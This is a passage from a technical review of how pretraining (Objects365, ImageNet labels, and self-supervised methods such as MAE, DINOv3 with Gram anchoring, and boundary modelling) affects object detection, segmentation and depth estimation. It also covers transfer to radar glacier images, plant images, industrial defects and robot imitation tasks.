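D-FINE, another DETR-style detector, shows a similar pattern. Jocher and colleagues list its scores after training on COCO alone, and Feng and colleagues list them with Objects365 pretraining. Across four model sizes, the models pretrained on Objects365 score 2.0 to 3.1 points higher in AP50 and 2.5 to 4.4 points higher in AP75.

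The gain is larger at the strict threshold in all eight comparisons, as the task gap predicts. In GTR, AP50 rises by about 4% and AP75 by 6 or 7%. However, the strict threshold also leaves more room for improvement. As a share of the points that GTR was missing, the gain is about 8 to 12% at 0.5 and 8 to 10% at 0.75. On this measure, the gain is no larger for tight boxes, unlike in Li and colleagues' VOC results. The large gains on small objects are also ambiguous, because small objects are hard both to recognise and to locate.

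GTR probably gains more from Objects365 than YOLO26 does partly because it trains on COCO for far fewer epochs. Without Objects365, GTR gets only 30 epochs of detection training, whereas Jocher and colleagues trained YOLO26 from scratch on COCO for 500 epochs and reached 47.4 AP. Extra boxes may also matter more for a DETR-style decoder, which YOLO26 doesn't have. The long schedule on COCO alone doesn't necessarily take more compute than pretraining on Objects365, which is several times larger than COCO and which YOLO26 trains on for 150 epochs.

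None of this compares boxes directly with ImageNet labels. Before GTR is trained on Objects365, its backbone is trained to reproduce the features of a DINOv3 model adapted for detection. That step matters far more than Objects365 does. It raised the small model's AP from 31.1 to 50.7 when COCO was the only detection training data.

Pretraining on Objects365 can still change which detector looks best. Without it, the large GTR scores 55.5 AP, behind ECDet-L, which also skips it and scores 57.0. With Objects365, GTR scores 58.9, ahead of ECDet-L. Comparing two detectors' architectures therefore means little if only one was pretrained on the extra boxes.

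## Self-supervised pretraining and dense features

GTR gained most from a backbone trained to imitate a DINOv3 model, which learned from photographs without human labels. Self-supervised pretraining can narrow the task gap without bounding boxes because some of its tasks set a separate target for each position in the image. On full COCO, where ImageNet labels gave no lasting benefit, pretraining on such a task beat training from scratch by 1.4 to 2.6 AP. Pretraining on a self-supervised task that compares whole images did no better than pretraining on ImageNet labels.

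### What each training task requires of a position

Many of these methods use a Vision Transformer (ViT) as the backbone. A typical ViT cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and keeps a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. Its attention layers update every token with information from the others. The patch tokens are the ViT's dense features. Most ViTs also have a class token, which belongs to no patch and summarises the whole image.

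Contrastive learning, the family that includes MoCo-v2 and SimCLR, works on summaries of whole images. The training program makes two versions of a photograph with random crops and colour changes, and the network turns each version into one vector. For a vector q from the first version, the loss is

L = −log [ exp(q · k₊ / τ) / Σ_i exp(q · k_i / τ) ]

where k₊ is the vector from the second version, the k_i are k₊ and the vectors from many other photographs, and τ is a constant that sets how much small differences in similarity matter. The loss is low when q is much closer to k₊ than to the rest.

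The loss requires the vectors for two crops of the same image to match, even if a dog is small and on the left in one crop but large and on the right in the other. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Instance Localization for Self-supervised Detection Pretraining* that this teaches the network to ignore position and size. Like a classification loss, it sets no target for any single position.

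The paper that introduced InsLoc, a contrastive method, measured the effect by dividing photographs into a grid of regions and training a linear classifier to predict each region's position from its features. InsLoc pastes two crops of one photograph onto different backgrounds and compares only the features inside the pasted boxes, so the network has to separate the pasted crop from its surroundings. SwAV and BYOL in the table are two other methods that match whole images.

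| Pretraining | ImageNet classification (%) | Region location (%) | COCO AP, 1× schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 70.1 | 58.4 | 34.0 |
| BYOL | 74.3 | 67.6 | 37.5 |
| MoCo-v2 | 67.7 | 71.9 | 38.9 |
| InsLoc | 61.7 | 74.2 | 39.5 |

Detection AP follows the location scores, not the classification scores. However, the detector in this table had no feature pyramid network (FPN). With an FPN and a 2× schedule, SwAV and BYOL both reached 42.3 AP, slightly above MoCo-v2's 41.7, while InsLoc still led with 43.2. An FPN also uses the backbone's earlier, finer grids, which may make up for poor location information in the last one. The detector trained from scratch reached only 38.4 AP on this schedule, which is too short for it to catch up.

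Masked autoencoding sets a target for each hidden patch. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, describe the best-known version, MAE, which works as follows:

1. The program hides 75% of the patches at random, and the backbone processes only the 49 that remain.
2. A small decoder receives the 49 resulting tokens and a placeholder for each of the 147 hidden patches. Added numbers tell it where each patch belongs.
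3. The decoder predicts the 768 pixel values of every hidden patch (16 by 16 pixels in three colours). The loss is the mean squared error over the hidden patches.
4. After pretraining, engineers discard the decoder and keep the backbone.

A network trained to fill in missing patches gets a high loss if it correctly infers a dog's ear but draws it one patch too far left. If only a few patches were missing, the network could often fill them in by continuing nearby lines and textures. With three quarters missing, it probably has to work out what the objects are and how far they extend.

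MAE also depends much less on augmentation than BYOL and SimCLR do. With no random crops or flips in pretraining, its ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning was 84.0%, compared with 84.9% for the standard version. BYOL and SimCLR lose 13 and 28 points of accuracy when cropping is the only augmentation. Both are trained to give shifted crops of an image the same features, while MAE is not.

However, MAE's features are hard to use without fine-tuning. A linear classifier on the frozen backbone reached 73.5% on ImageNet, and fine-tuning just the last transformer block raised this to 81.0%. This fits Lin and colleagues' detection results, in which a backbone pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images performed best when fine-tuned but worst when frozen.

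Self-distillation takes its targets from a second copy of the network. The copy, called the teacher, is a slowly moving average of the network being trained, called the student:

teacher weights ← λ × teacher weights + (1 − λ) × student weights

with λ close to 1. In the DINO method, the teacher and the student receive different crops of a photograph. Each turns its class token into probabilities over thousands of categories that have no names and that emerge during training. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities p_t with its own, p_s, by minimising −Σ_c p_t(c) log p_s(c). Both networks could achieve a low loss by giving the same answer for every image, so the program adjusts the teacher's outputs to keep many categories in use.

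DINO's loss again applies to whole images. iBOT adds a loss for individual positions. It hides some patches from the student, which must predict the probabilities that the teacher outputs for those patches when given the full image. DINOv2 and DINOv3 combine the two losses. MAE's patch targets are fixed pixels, whereas theirs are teacher outputs that change throughout training, so the outputs can gradually become less specific to their positions.

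### One detector, five starting points

In *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2021) compared several of these methods with a well-trained detector that had no pretraining. They used Mask R-CNN with either a ViT-B backbone (about 86 million weights) or a ViT-L backbone (about 300 million).

Detection images of 1024 by 1024 pixels contain 4,096 patches, 21 times as many as in pretraining. Attention compares every pair of patches, so the number of comparisons grows more than 400-fold. To reduce the computation, Li and colleagues restricted attention in most layers to windows of 14 by 14 patches and kept attention over the whole image in four. They also resized the ViT's single feature grid to four resolutions for the FPN.

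The detector started from one of five sets of backbone weights:

- random weights
- supervised weights, from training on ImageNet's class labels for 300 epochs (ViT-B) or 200 epochs (ViT-L)
- MoCo v3, a contrastive method for ViTs, after 300 epochs
- BEiT, which hides patches and predicts a code for each one instead of its pixels, after 800 epochs
- MAE, after 1,600 epochs

All the pretraining used ImageNet photographs, except that the network that produces BEiT's codes was trained on about 250 million other images.

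In the 2018 experiments, detectors trained from scratch had to use settings chosen for fine-tuning. Here, Li and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and weight decay separately for each starting point, using ViT-B. In this search, the best weight decay was twice as high for random weights as for pretrained ones. They then tuned drop path, which randomly skips parts of the network during training to limit overfitting. Drop path added up to 2 AP when training from scratch. The pretrained detectors were trained for 25, 50 or 100 epochs, and those starting from random weights for 100, 200 or 400. The table shows the best result for each starting point.

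| Starting weights | Box AP, ViT-B | Box AP, ViT-L | Mask AP, ViT-B | Mask AP, ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.9 | 50.7 | 43.6 | 44.9 |
| Supervised | 47.9 | 49.3 | 42.9 | 43.9 |
| MoCo v3 | 47.9 | 49.3 | 42.7 | 44.0 |
| BEiT | 49.8 | 53.3 | 44.4 | 47.1 |
| MAE | 50.3 | 53.3 | 44.9 | 47.2 |

With a ViT-B backbone, a detector pretrained on class labels scores 1.0 box AP lower than one trained from scratch. With ViT-L, the gap is 1.4. Zoph and colleagues and Facebook AI had found losses of 1.0 and 0.7, respectively, with other backbones. Pretraining with MoCo v3 does just as badly as pretraining on labels, and Zoph and colleagues found the same for SimCLR. A likely cause is that all these methods train the network on one summary per image.

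MAE, pretrained on the same photographs, beats training from scratch by 1.4 AP with ViT-B and 2.6 with ViT-L. Moving from ViT-B to ViT-L adds 3.0 AP with MAE, compared with 1.8 from scratch and 1.4 with supervised weights. All the pretrained detectors, including the supervised one, converge about four times faster than those trained from scratch.

MAE's 1,600 epochs are less of an unfair advantage than they seem, because its backbone processes only a quarter of each image. In 800 epochs it processes as many patches as it would in 200 epochs of full images, the length of the supervised ViT-L training. MAE weights from an 800-epoch run gave 53.1 AP, 3.8 more than the supervised weights. The full 1,600 epochs took 31 hours, compared with 36 hours for MoCo v3's 300 epochs on the same hardware.

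BEiT's extra images don't seem to explain its success either. When He and colleagues made MAE predict BEiT's codes instead of normalised pixels, detection AP changed by at most 0.1. Predicting hidden patches seems to matter more than the exact form of the target.

A weak baseline is a more serious concern, because a ViT from scratch has to learn things that a convolutional network has built in. But the ViT-B trained from scratch scored 48.9 AP, the same as a ResNet-101 that Li and colleagues trained from scratch for 400 epochs. Most detectors showed signs of overfitting on the longest schedules, so longer training alone would probably not have closed the gap, though heavier regularisation or stronger augmentation might have helped. Li and colleagues also reused ViT-B's learning rate and weight decay for ViT-L, which makes the 2.6-point lead for ViT-L somewhat less certain than the 1.4-point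 lead for ViT-B.

### Which errors masking reduces

Overall AP doesn't show whether MAE's lead comes from better recognition or better location, so Li and colleagues sorted the detectors' errors with a tool called TIDE. It calculates how much AP would rise if someone corrected every error of one kind. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, the main kinds are:

- a classification error, where the box fits but the class is wrong
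- a location error, where the class is right but the IoU is only between 0.1 and 0.5
- a background error, where the box covers no object
- a missed object, which no box accounts for

Detectors from all five starting points made similar numbers of classification errors on well-placed boxes. Those pretrained by masking (MAE and BEiT) made fewer location errors than those pretrained with labels or MoCo v3, and those trained from scratch fell in between. The difference in missed objects was larger, with the MAE and BEiT detectors missing far fewer. Finding more objects also led to slightly more background errors.

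These results support part of the 2018 argument about the task gap. Supervised pretraining led to more location errors than no pretraining, as one would expect if training on whole images leaves features less suited to placing boxes. Pretraining on a task with a target at each position led to fewer location errors than no pretraining.

These results don't show that masking makes boxes precise. A box with an IoU of 0.4 is badly misplaced, and TIDE's threshold of 0.5 can't distinguish a box that barely passes from one that fits almost perfectly. Separate AP50 and AP75 scores would have helped. Missed objects are also ambiguous evidence, because a detector can miss a half-hidden chair and still place boxes accurately on the chairs it recognises.

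Masking also helps with classification. In the MAE paper, He and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-L to classify ImageNet photographs and reached 85.9% accuracy, compared with 82.6% when training from scratch. MAE seems to build better features in general, which help a detector most with finding objects.

### Dense features can get worse during pretraining

Longer pretraining with self-distillation can improve a network's summary of an image but make its patch features worse. *DINOv3* documents this in models trained with both the DINO and iBOT losses. The largest trained for a million iterations on about 1.7 billion curated web images and several public datasets, with ImageNet photographs making up 10% of the training.

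To track how the features changed, the researchers froze the network at different points in training and trained a single linear layer on top. ImageNet accuracy, measured from the class token, rose throughout. Segmentation accuracy on VOC, measured from the patch tokens, peaked after about 200,000 iterations and then declined, falling below its early level in the 7-billion-parameter model.

At 200,000 iterations, the patches with features similar to a chosen patch's mostly belonged to the same part of the scene. By 600,000, many unrelated patches had similar features too. Patch tokens also became more like the class token, so each one apparently contained more about the whole image and less about its own position. The image-level loss seems to dominate the patch-level one as training goes on.

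*DINOv3* reports this problem in models larger than ViT-L, but smaller models can have it too. Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, found some decline in all sixteen self-supervised methods they tested, mostly with ResNet-50 or a small ViT. The decline also appeared when they fine-tuned the backbone. A domain gap can't be the whole cause, because a DINO network pretrained and tested on COCO photographs still finished training 4.0 points of mean IoU below its best.

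They then looked for a better stopping point without labels. Their method uses the patch features to estimate how well separated different groups of patches are and how many independent directions the features use. Choosing an earlier checkpoint of each network this way raised mean IoU by an average of 3.0 points across four segmentation datasets.

Methods differ widely around that average. On VOC, MoCo v3 improved from 5.9 to 42.0 and DINO from 45.8 to 56.3, but MAE only from 47.9 to 48.9. Without MoCo v3, the average gain over all four datasets is about 2 points, and nine of the sixteen methods gained less than 1 point on average, so the decline is widespread but often small. MAE's small loss makes sense if fixed pixel targets keep its features tied to their positions, although SwAV, which has no such targets, lost even less.

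This decline might also explain some of MoCo v3's poor result in the detection benchmark. Li and colleagues used the final weights from 300 epochs of pretraining, and weights from an earlier epoch might have worked better. This is only a guess, because their MoCo v3 backbones were larger than the one Dai and colleagues tested.

### Gram anchoring

*DINOv3*'s remedy, Gram anchoring, uses an earlier version of the network as a reference for how similar the patches of an image should be to one another. Let X_S be a matrix with one row of features per patch from the current student, each row scaled to length 1, and X_G the same matrix from the earlier network. The added loss is

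L_Gram = ‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each product is a Gram matrix, a table of the similarities between all pairs of patches. The loss adds up the squared differences between the two tables.

Suppose two patches show a cat and a third shows a sofa. In the earlier network, the cat patches have a similarity of 0.9 with each other and 0.1 with the sofa. After long training, the cat patches still have a similarity of 0.9 with each other, but 0.6 with the sofa. Four entries in the table have changed by 0.5 (two pairs, each counted in both orders), so the loss is 4 × 0.5² = 1. Training then pushes the cat and sofa features apart again. If all the features changed together and their similarities stayed the same, the loss would be zero, so the network can keep learning.

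The researchers added this loss only after a million iterations, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. The best reference came from processing images at twice the usual resolution and then shrinking the feature grid, which smooths out noise. The table shows scores from linear layers trained on the frozen network. ADE20K is a segmentation dataset of varied scenes, and NYUv2 tests depth estimation on indoor photographs.

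| Earlier network used as reference | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ADE20K mean IoU | NYUv2 depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
| 200,000 iterations, normal resolution | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| 200,000 iterations, double resolution | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| 100,000 iterations, double resolution | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

Gram anchoring improves segmentation by 5.4 points and reduces depth error by about 8%, but lowers classification accuracy by 0.2 points. Using a checkpoint from one million iterations as the reference gave worse results, as expected, because its patch features had already degraded.

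These tests kept the backbone frozen, as with the DINOv3 detector, so they measure the quality of the features without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might repair some of the damage even without Gram anchoring.

A location-sensitive task may also need more from features than similarity between patches within one image. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a version of Gram anchoring with a DINO network as the reference. In a ViT-B, it made the features much better for matching points between images but had little consistent effect on how much information they contained about a patch's appearance. In a ViT-L, it improved appearance information in the deep layers but did not reliably improve matching. Other remedies may work better for small models. *CODI* (2026) reports a segmentation score 1.2 points higher than Gram anchoring's when each method was used to continue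 training the same small DINOv2 network.

### Learning to predict boundaries

Gram anchoring preserves location information that the network already had. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes masked boundary modelling, which is meant to add more by making the network predict the boundaries in an image. The method builds on DINO and iBOT and needs no human-drawn outlines.

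The teacher represents boundaries as short straight lines. For each pixel near a line, it predicts the distance to the line, the direction towards it and the angles to its two ends. One pixel's values are enough to reconstruct the whole line, so predictions from many pixels can be combined to locate it, and the result can be usable even when individual predictions are poor. This matters early in training, when the teacher's weights are still almost random. A small, frozen corner detector supplies points that the lines can attach to, and a statistical test removes lines that could easily have arisen by chance.

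The program then hides every patch that a line crosses, along with the usual random ones. For each of these boundary patches, the student predicts the teacher's iBOT output and the distances and angles of the line. Fu and colleagues divided the distances and angles into bins and treated the prediction as classification, because training collapsed when the network predicted the numbers directly.

They tested the parts of the method with a ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet photographs, keeping the other training settings the same. To measure classification, they gave each image the label of its nearest neighbours in feature space. For depth, they trained a linear layer on the frozen network and measured the share of NYUv2 pixels whose predicted depth was within about 25% of the true depth.

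| Pretraining | Classification (%) | Depth accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO and iBOT | 81.6 | 81.4 |
| Boundary patches hidden, iBOT target only | 81.4 | 81.2 |
| Boundary patches hidden, boundary target only | 81.8 | 84.4 |
| Boundary patches hidden, both targets | 82.0 | 84.7 |
| Both targets and a new position encoding | 82.4 | 84.9 |

Hiding the boundary patches doesn't help by itself, but predicting the boundaries adds 3.0 points of depth accuracy over the baseline. The full recipe gains 3.5 points in depth and 0.8 in classification. The new position encoding, which is unrelated to boundaries, accounts for 0.2 points of the depth gain and 0.4 points, or about half, of the classification gain. The depth gain is good evidence that changing the pretraining task can improve spatial information without changing the photographs, and here classification did not get worse.

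Fu and colleagues then trained LingBot-Vision, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on 161 million images. With frozen features, its depth error on NYUv2 was 0.296, slightly lower than the 0.309 of DINOv3, which has 7 billion weights. DINOv3 was better at depth in road scenes, segmentation on ADE20K (55.9 versus 53.5) and ImageNet classification. LingBot-Vision's training also included 100,000 iterations of Gram anchoring, so the boundary task didn't replace it.

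### Does the benefit grow with more data?

In the 2018 experiments, the advantage of pretraining disappeared as the labelled dataset grew, but Fu and colleagues report that it increased with more training data. They fine-tuned two pretrained backbones for depth completion, which fills in the gaps in a depth camera's measurements, on training sets of 3 million, 20 million and 150 million samples.

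At 3 million samples, LingBot-Vision and DINOv2 scored almost the same on a strict measure of depth accuracy. Between 20 million and 150 million samples, LingBot-Vision's score rose from 0.777 to 0.795, while DINOv2's rose only from 0.752 to 0.755, so the gap grew from 0.025 to 0.040.

This doesn't reverse the 2018 pattern, because the test included no backbone trained from scratch. With 150 million samples, such a backbone might have caught up with DINOv2, with both pretrained backbones, or with neither. The result does show that the kind of pretraining can affect accuracy even when the target dataset is very large.

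DINOv2 is also an older baseline. Fu and colleagues compared three ViT-L backbones on the same training data. On indoor scenes with large missing areas, the error was 0.152 with DINOv2, 0.114 with DINOv3 and 0.094 with LingBot-Vision. DINOv3 closed about two thirds of the gap between DINOv2 and LingBot-Vision on that test, but the comparison across dataset sizes doesn't include DINOv3.

Li and colleagues' COCO benchmark is much stronger evidence that the 2018 finding doesn't apply to all pretraining. It included long training from scratch with its own settings, and MAE pretraining still gave higher accuracy on the full dataset. Pretraining with ImageNet labels again gave no benefit in final accuracy. But Li and colleagues tested only one dataset size, so we don't know whether MAE's lead would grow or shrink with ten times as many labelled boxes.

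## When the target images look unlike ImageNet

Most of the evidence so far comes from everyday photographs, which look similar to ImageNet images. But many people who adapt ImageNet weights work with radar scans, retinal images or X-rays of metal parts.

ImageNet features should be less useful when the target images look very different from ImageNet, and in the 19-task benchmark pretraining helped much less on satellite and medical images than on ordinary photographs. But recent studies in specialised fields report large gains from ImageNet weights, even on location-sensitive tasks. In one study, a network trained from scratch placed the front of a glacier more than twice as far from its true position as a network pretrained on ImageNet did.

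The gain from pretraining depends on how useful the pretrained features are and how much the network could learn from the target data alone. Specialised fields tend to have a large domain gap, which lowers the gain, but also few labels, which raises it. The table sorts the evidence by domain gap and task gap.

| | Classification | Location-sensitive tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Images like ImageNet's | flowers, pets and other photographs in the 19-task benchmark | COCO and VOC; street and indoor scenes |
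| Images unlike ImageNet's | retinal images, chest X-rays, sonar | glacier fronts in radar images, defects in X-rays, plant outlines, simulated robot tasks; aerial, underwater and synthetic scenes |

### Two thousand transfers

The results on street, indoor, aerial, underwater and synthetic scenes come mainly from one large study, *Factors of Influence for Transfer Learning across Diverse Appearance Domains* (Mensink, Uijlings and colleagues, 2021). The study covers more than 2,000 experiments on 20 datasets, which also include everyday photographs and close-ups of dogs. Its tasks are semantic segmentation, object detection, keypoint detection and depth estimation, all of which depend on where things are in the image.

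Apart from some controls, every network started from the same ImageNet weights. The researchers trained it on a second dataset, the source, then gave it a new head and fine-tuned it on the target. They compared the result with a network that went straight from ImageNet to the target:

gain = 100 × (score with the extra source ÷ score with ImageNet alone − 1)

If an extra source raises mean IoU from 50 to 55, the gain is 10%. For depth, where a lower error is better, the sign is reversed. This formula measures the gain from a further stage of training after ImageNet pretraining, not the gain from ImageNet pretraining over random weights.

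For most targets, at least one source beat ImageNet alone. In the small-data experiments, where most targets had only 150 labelled images, the best source improved results by more than 2% for 85% of the 27 targets and by more than 10% for 67%. With the full training sets, these shares fell to 56% and 19%. Choosing the best of many sources inflates these figures somewhat, because some of the winners were probably lucky. A typical source did worse than ImageNet alone. In the small-data experiments, 56% of all transfers lost more than 2%, while 21% gained more than 2%.

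The next table shows how often a source helped or hurt by more than 2%, depending on how it differed from the target.

| Source compared with target | Helped, few labels | Hurt, few labels | Helped, all labels | Hurt, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of image, same task | 69% | 17% | 33% | 22% |
| Same kind of image, different task | 43% | 37% | 22% | 39% |
| Different kind of image, same task | 14% | 55% | 8% | 43% |
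| Different kind of image, different task | 5% | 79% | 7% | 64% |

Changing the kind of image hurt transfer more than changing the task did, and Mensink and colleagues conclude that image domain is the most important factor. However, all four tasks depend on location, so a "different task" here means something like training on segmentation before detection. Moving from image classification to detection may be a larger change, so the table doesn't show that this change is unimportant for ImageNet pretraining.

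They also measured how different two datasets look by turning 1,000 images from each into feature vectors and averaging the distance from each target image to the nearest source image. This distance had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the gain, compared with 0.12 for the size of the source dataset. In a separate test with at most 1,500 images per source, the correlation was 0.42. The correlation fell to 0.06 when they measured from each source image to the nearest target image instead.

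A good source dataset needs to include images like the target's, but it can include many other kinds too. Pretraining on everyday photographs like those in COCO, which include street scenes and rooms, helped with driving and indoor targets. With few labels, no driving or indoor source helped with segmenting everyday photographs. ImageNet's breadth may be one reason it is a reasonable starting point for so many tasks.

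Two smaller experiments bear on the task gap. In the first, the researchers replaced the main backbone, HRNet, with ResNet-50, which has a coarser grid of features. More of the segmentation sources then helped, possibly because they taught the network to make localised predictions. In the second, they took a network pretrained on ImageNet with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that matches whole images, and continued the same training on COCO images. This slightly improved classification on COCO but lowered segmentation scores on every target, by an average of 7 points of mean IoU, even though the new images came from the right domain.

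Mensink and colleagues also trained networks from random weights, and ImageNet pretraining gave better results every time. On the full segmentation datasets, it improved scores by 5% to 46%. This may not contradict the 2018 tie, because half of the 17 segmentation datasets have about 7,000 training images or fewer. The researchers also chose the number of training steps using networks that started from ImageNet weights, and they don't report a longer schedule for training from scratch. In the 2018 experiments, the pretrained ResNet-50 detector led by about 10% in relative terms on the 2× schedule, but that lead disappeared with more training.

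### Glacier fronts in radar images

A calving front is the line where a glacier ends in water and icebergs break off. Researchers track these fronts with satellite radar, which works through cloud and polar night but produces grainy images that look nothing like ordinary photographs. *SSL4SAR* (Gourmelon, Dreier and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset of 681 such images of seven glaciers. The 122 test images show two glaciers that are not in the training images.

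The networks label each pixel as ocean, glacier, rock or missing data, and a program then extracts the glacier front, the boundary between ocean and glacier. The error is the average distance between the predicted and true fronts, measured from each pixel on either line to the nearest pixel on the other. The table gives this error in metres, with the spread over five training runs. HookFormer uses only transformer layers, while TYRION combines a transformer backbone with a convolutional decoder.

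| Network | Random starting weights | ImageNet starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| HookFormer | 938 ± 90 | 360 ± 13 |
| TYRION | 682 ± 101 | 342 ± 25 |
| TYRION, pretrained on radar images with hidden patches | 773 ± 92 | 300 ± 60 |
| TYRION, pretrained on whole radar images | 574 ± 92 | 293 ± 54 |

Without ImageNet weights, HookFormer's error is 2.6 times as large and TYRION's is twice as large. Both differences are far bigger than the spread between runs. HookFormer trained from scratch also found no front in an average of 25 of the 122 test images.

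The last two rows cover pretraining on images from the target domain. Gourmelon and colleagues collected 9,562 unlabelled radar images of 14 Arctic glaciers and one ordinary satellite image of each glacier. The network learned to predict the ordinary image from the radar image, with or without some patches hidden. On its own, this pretraining was much worse than ImageNet pretraining, and one version was no better than random weights. Adding it after ImageNet pretraining gave the lowest errors, but with five runs the improvement over ImageNet alone was not statistically significant.

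ImageNet has human labels and over a hundred times as many images as the radar collection, so its better result doesn't mean that a small domain gap is worthless. The difference in size may be even larger. Gourmelon and colleagues describe ImageNet as having over 14 million images, so their weights may come from that full collection rather than the usual 1.28 million.

The score is a distance, but it reflects more than how precisely the network places a front. Ten people who marked the same fronts differed by an average of 38 metres, so an error of several hundred metres usually means that the network has misidentified something. In their worst cases, the best models confused glacier ice with the floating mixture of sea ice and icebergs in front of it, or marked a stretch of coastline as a front. ImageNet weights clearly help the network find the right boundary, but large mistakes dominate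 the average, so it is hard to tell whether the weights also help the network trace that boundary more exactly.

Training from scratch was likely to do badly here because there was little data and transformers usually need more of it than convolutional networks. At most 559 images were available for training, and a tenth of those went to validation. Gourmelon and colleagues used strong augmentation, but they don't report training the networks from scratch for longer than the pretrained ones.

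### Plant images used for two tasks

A plant study comes close to separating the two gaps because it uses the same kind of image for a task that depends on location and one that doesn't. In *Scalable In-Domain Self-Supervised Foundation Model for Dense Representation Transfer*, Guo, Majumder and colleagues (2026) pretrained a masked autoencoder (MAE) on more than 10 million tiles cut from plant images. They compared it with an MAE and a MoCo-v2 network, both pretrained without labels on ImageNet photographs, and with a network with random weights.

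The researchers kept all the backbones frozen. For segmentation, they trained a small head to separate plant from background and scored it with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the predicted and true regions. For retrieval, they averaged each tile's features, or took the maximum of each feature, and searched for similar tiles without further training. The table gives the average precision of the first five results using the maximum.

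| Frozen backbone | Segmentation, mean Dice | Retrieval, average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.036 | 0.952 |
| MoCo-v2, ImageNet photographs | 0.487 | 0.975 |
| MAE, ImageNet photographs | 0.799 | 0.969 |
| MAE, plant images | 0.869 | 0.983 |

Pretraining the MAE on plant images instead of ImageNet photographs adds 0.07 on segmentation and 0.014 on retrieval. Even random features score 0.952 on retrieval, so the gain there may be small only because there was little room to improve. When the researchers averaged the features instead of taking the maximum, the ImageNet MoCo-v2 network did slightly better than the plant model.

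Of the two networks pretrained on ImageNet, MoCo-v2 was slightly better than MAE at retrieval but 0.31 worse at segmentation. Both learned from ImageNet photographs, so the domain gap can't explain this reversal. It fits the pattern on COCO, where a pretraining task with a target at each position beat one that compares whole images. However, MoCo-v2 used a convolutional network and MAE a Vision Transformer, and a small head on a coarse convolutional grid would struggle with thin stems whatever the pretraining method. Still, for segmentation on these images, the pretraining method seems to matter more than the pretraining images.

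In-domain pretraining helped most when labels were scarce. With a tenth of the annotations, the plant MAE scored 0.749 and the ImageNet one 0.599, twice the gap with all the annotations. The whole benchmark has only 55 annotated images, about a fifth of them for testing, and Guo and colleagues report no repeated runs. Some of the benchmark images were also in the plant MAE's pretraining set, without their labels. Training the head on more background tiles and changing its loss raised the plant model's score from 0.869 to 0.911. That gain from ordinary tuning is more than half the gain from changing the pretraining domain with all the annotations.

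The score of 0.036 for random weights does not show what training from scratch would achieve, because those weights never changed. A backbone trained on the plant labels would probably do much better.

### Surface defects and X-rays

*Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection*, whose aircraft results appeared earlier, also covers three kinds of factory defect. It compares a ConvNeXt backbone pretrained on ImageNet labels with the same backbone trained to imitate DINOv3. Steel and rubber scores are mean IoU, and X-ray scores are AP50.

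| Defects in | Training images | ImageNet, frozen | ImageNet, fine-tuned | DINOv3, frozen | DINOv3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel surfaces | 5,332 | 62.0 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 64.0 |
| Rubber rings | 158 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 75.6 |
| Metal castings, X-ray | 706 | 21.3 | 29.7 | 7.9 | 27.8 |

After fine-tuning, the DINOv3 version scores higher on the two sets of ordinary camera images and lower on the X-rays. The differences are only 1.0 to 2.3 points, and each score comes from one run, so the reversal could be due to chance. With frozen features, DINOv3 scored 13 points lower than ImageNet on the X-rays, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. DINOv3 learned from far more images, so pretraining on more photographs evidently doesn't guarantee features that work on a very different kind of image.

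Freezing the ImageNet backbone lowered the score by 8.4 points on X-rays and by 1 point or less on steel and rubber, but these tests differed in their detectors as well as their images. The steel and rubber tests used Mask2Former, which has many layers after the backbone, while the X-ray test used Faster R-CNN. On the aircraft images, which came from an ordinary camera, freezing lowered the score by 10 points with Mask R-CNN, which is similar to Faster R-CNN. How well frozen ImageNet features work may therefore depend more on the layers after the backbone than on whether the images are X-rays.

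These results can help an engineer choose between two kinds of pretraining. They don't show how much either one helps compared with training from scratch, because none of the networks started from random weights.

### Robots that have to find objects

*CLASS* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trained robot arms to imitate recorded demonstrations. The network receives a camera image and the robot's own position and outputs the next movements, so it has to work out where things are. In one task, Push-T, the robot must push a T-shaped block onto a target precisely enough that the two overlap with an IoU above 90%.

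The five simulated tasks each had an easy and a hard version. In the easy version, the camera and colours were fixed. In the hard version, the viewpoint changed both between and during demonstrations, except in Push-T, where the colours changed between demonstrations instead. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three seeds, for the same ResNet-18 policy started from random and ImageNet weights.

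| Task | Demonstrations | Fixed, scratch | Fixed, ImageNet | Varied, scratch | Varied, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a square nut | 200 | 85 | 91 | 6 | 21 |
| Stacking three blocks | 1,000 | 86 | 94 | 28 | 61 |
| Two-armed transfer | 100 | 100 | 100 | 15 | 20 |
| Ten pick-and-place tasks | 500 | 91 | 97 | 4 | 19 |
| Push-T | 206 | 89 | 92 | 16 | 53 |

ImageNet weights add about 5 points on average in the fixed scenes and 21 in the varied ones. In Push-T, the gain rises from 3 points to 37 when the colours vary, although both versions require the same precision. The need for precise location therefore can't explain the difference, and domain gap can't easily explain it either, since the images are simple computer drawings in both versions. ImageNet features probably help most when a few hundred demonstrations can't cover every viewpoint or colour the network will encounter.

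The learning rate favoured the pretrained networks. Lee and colleagues trained the backbone at a tenth of the rate they used for the rest of the policy, to preserve pretrained features, and they kept this setting when the backbone started from random weights. A randomly initialised backbone has to change much more, so a higher rate might have narrowed the gap. Both versions trained for the same number of epochs.

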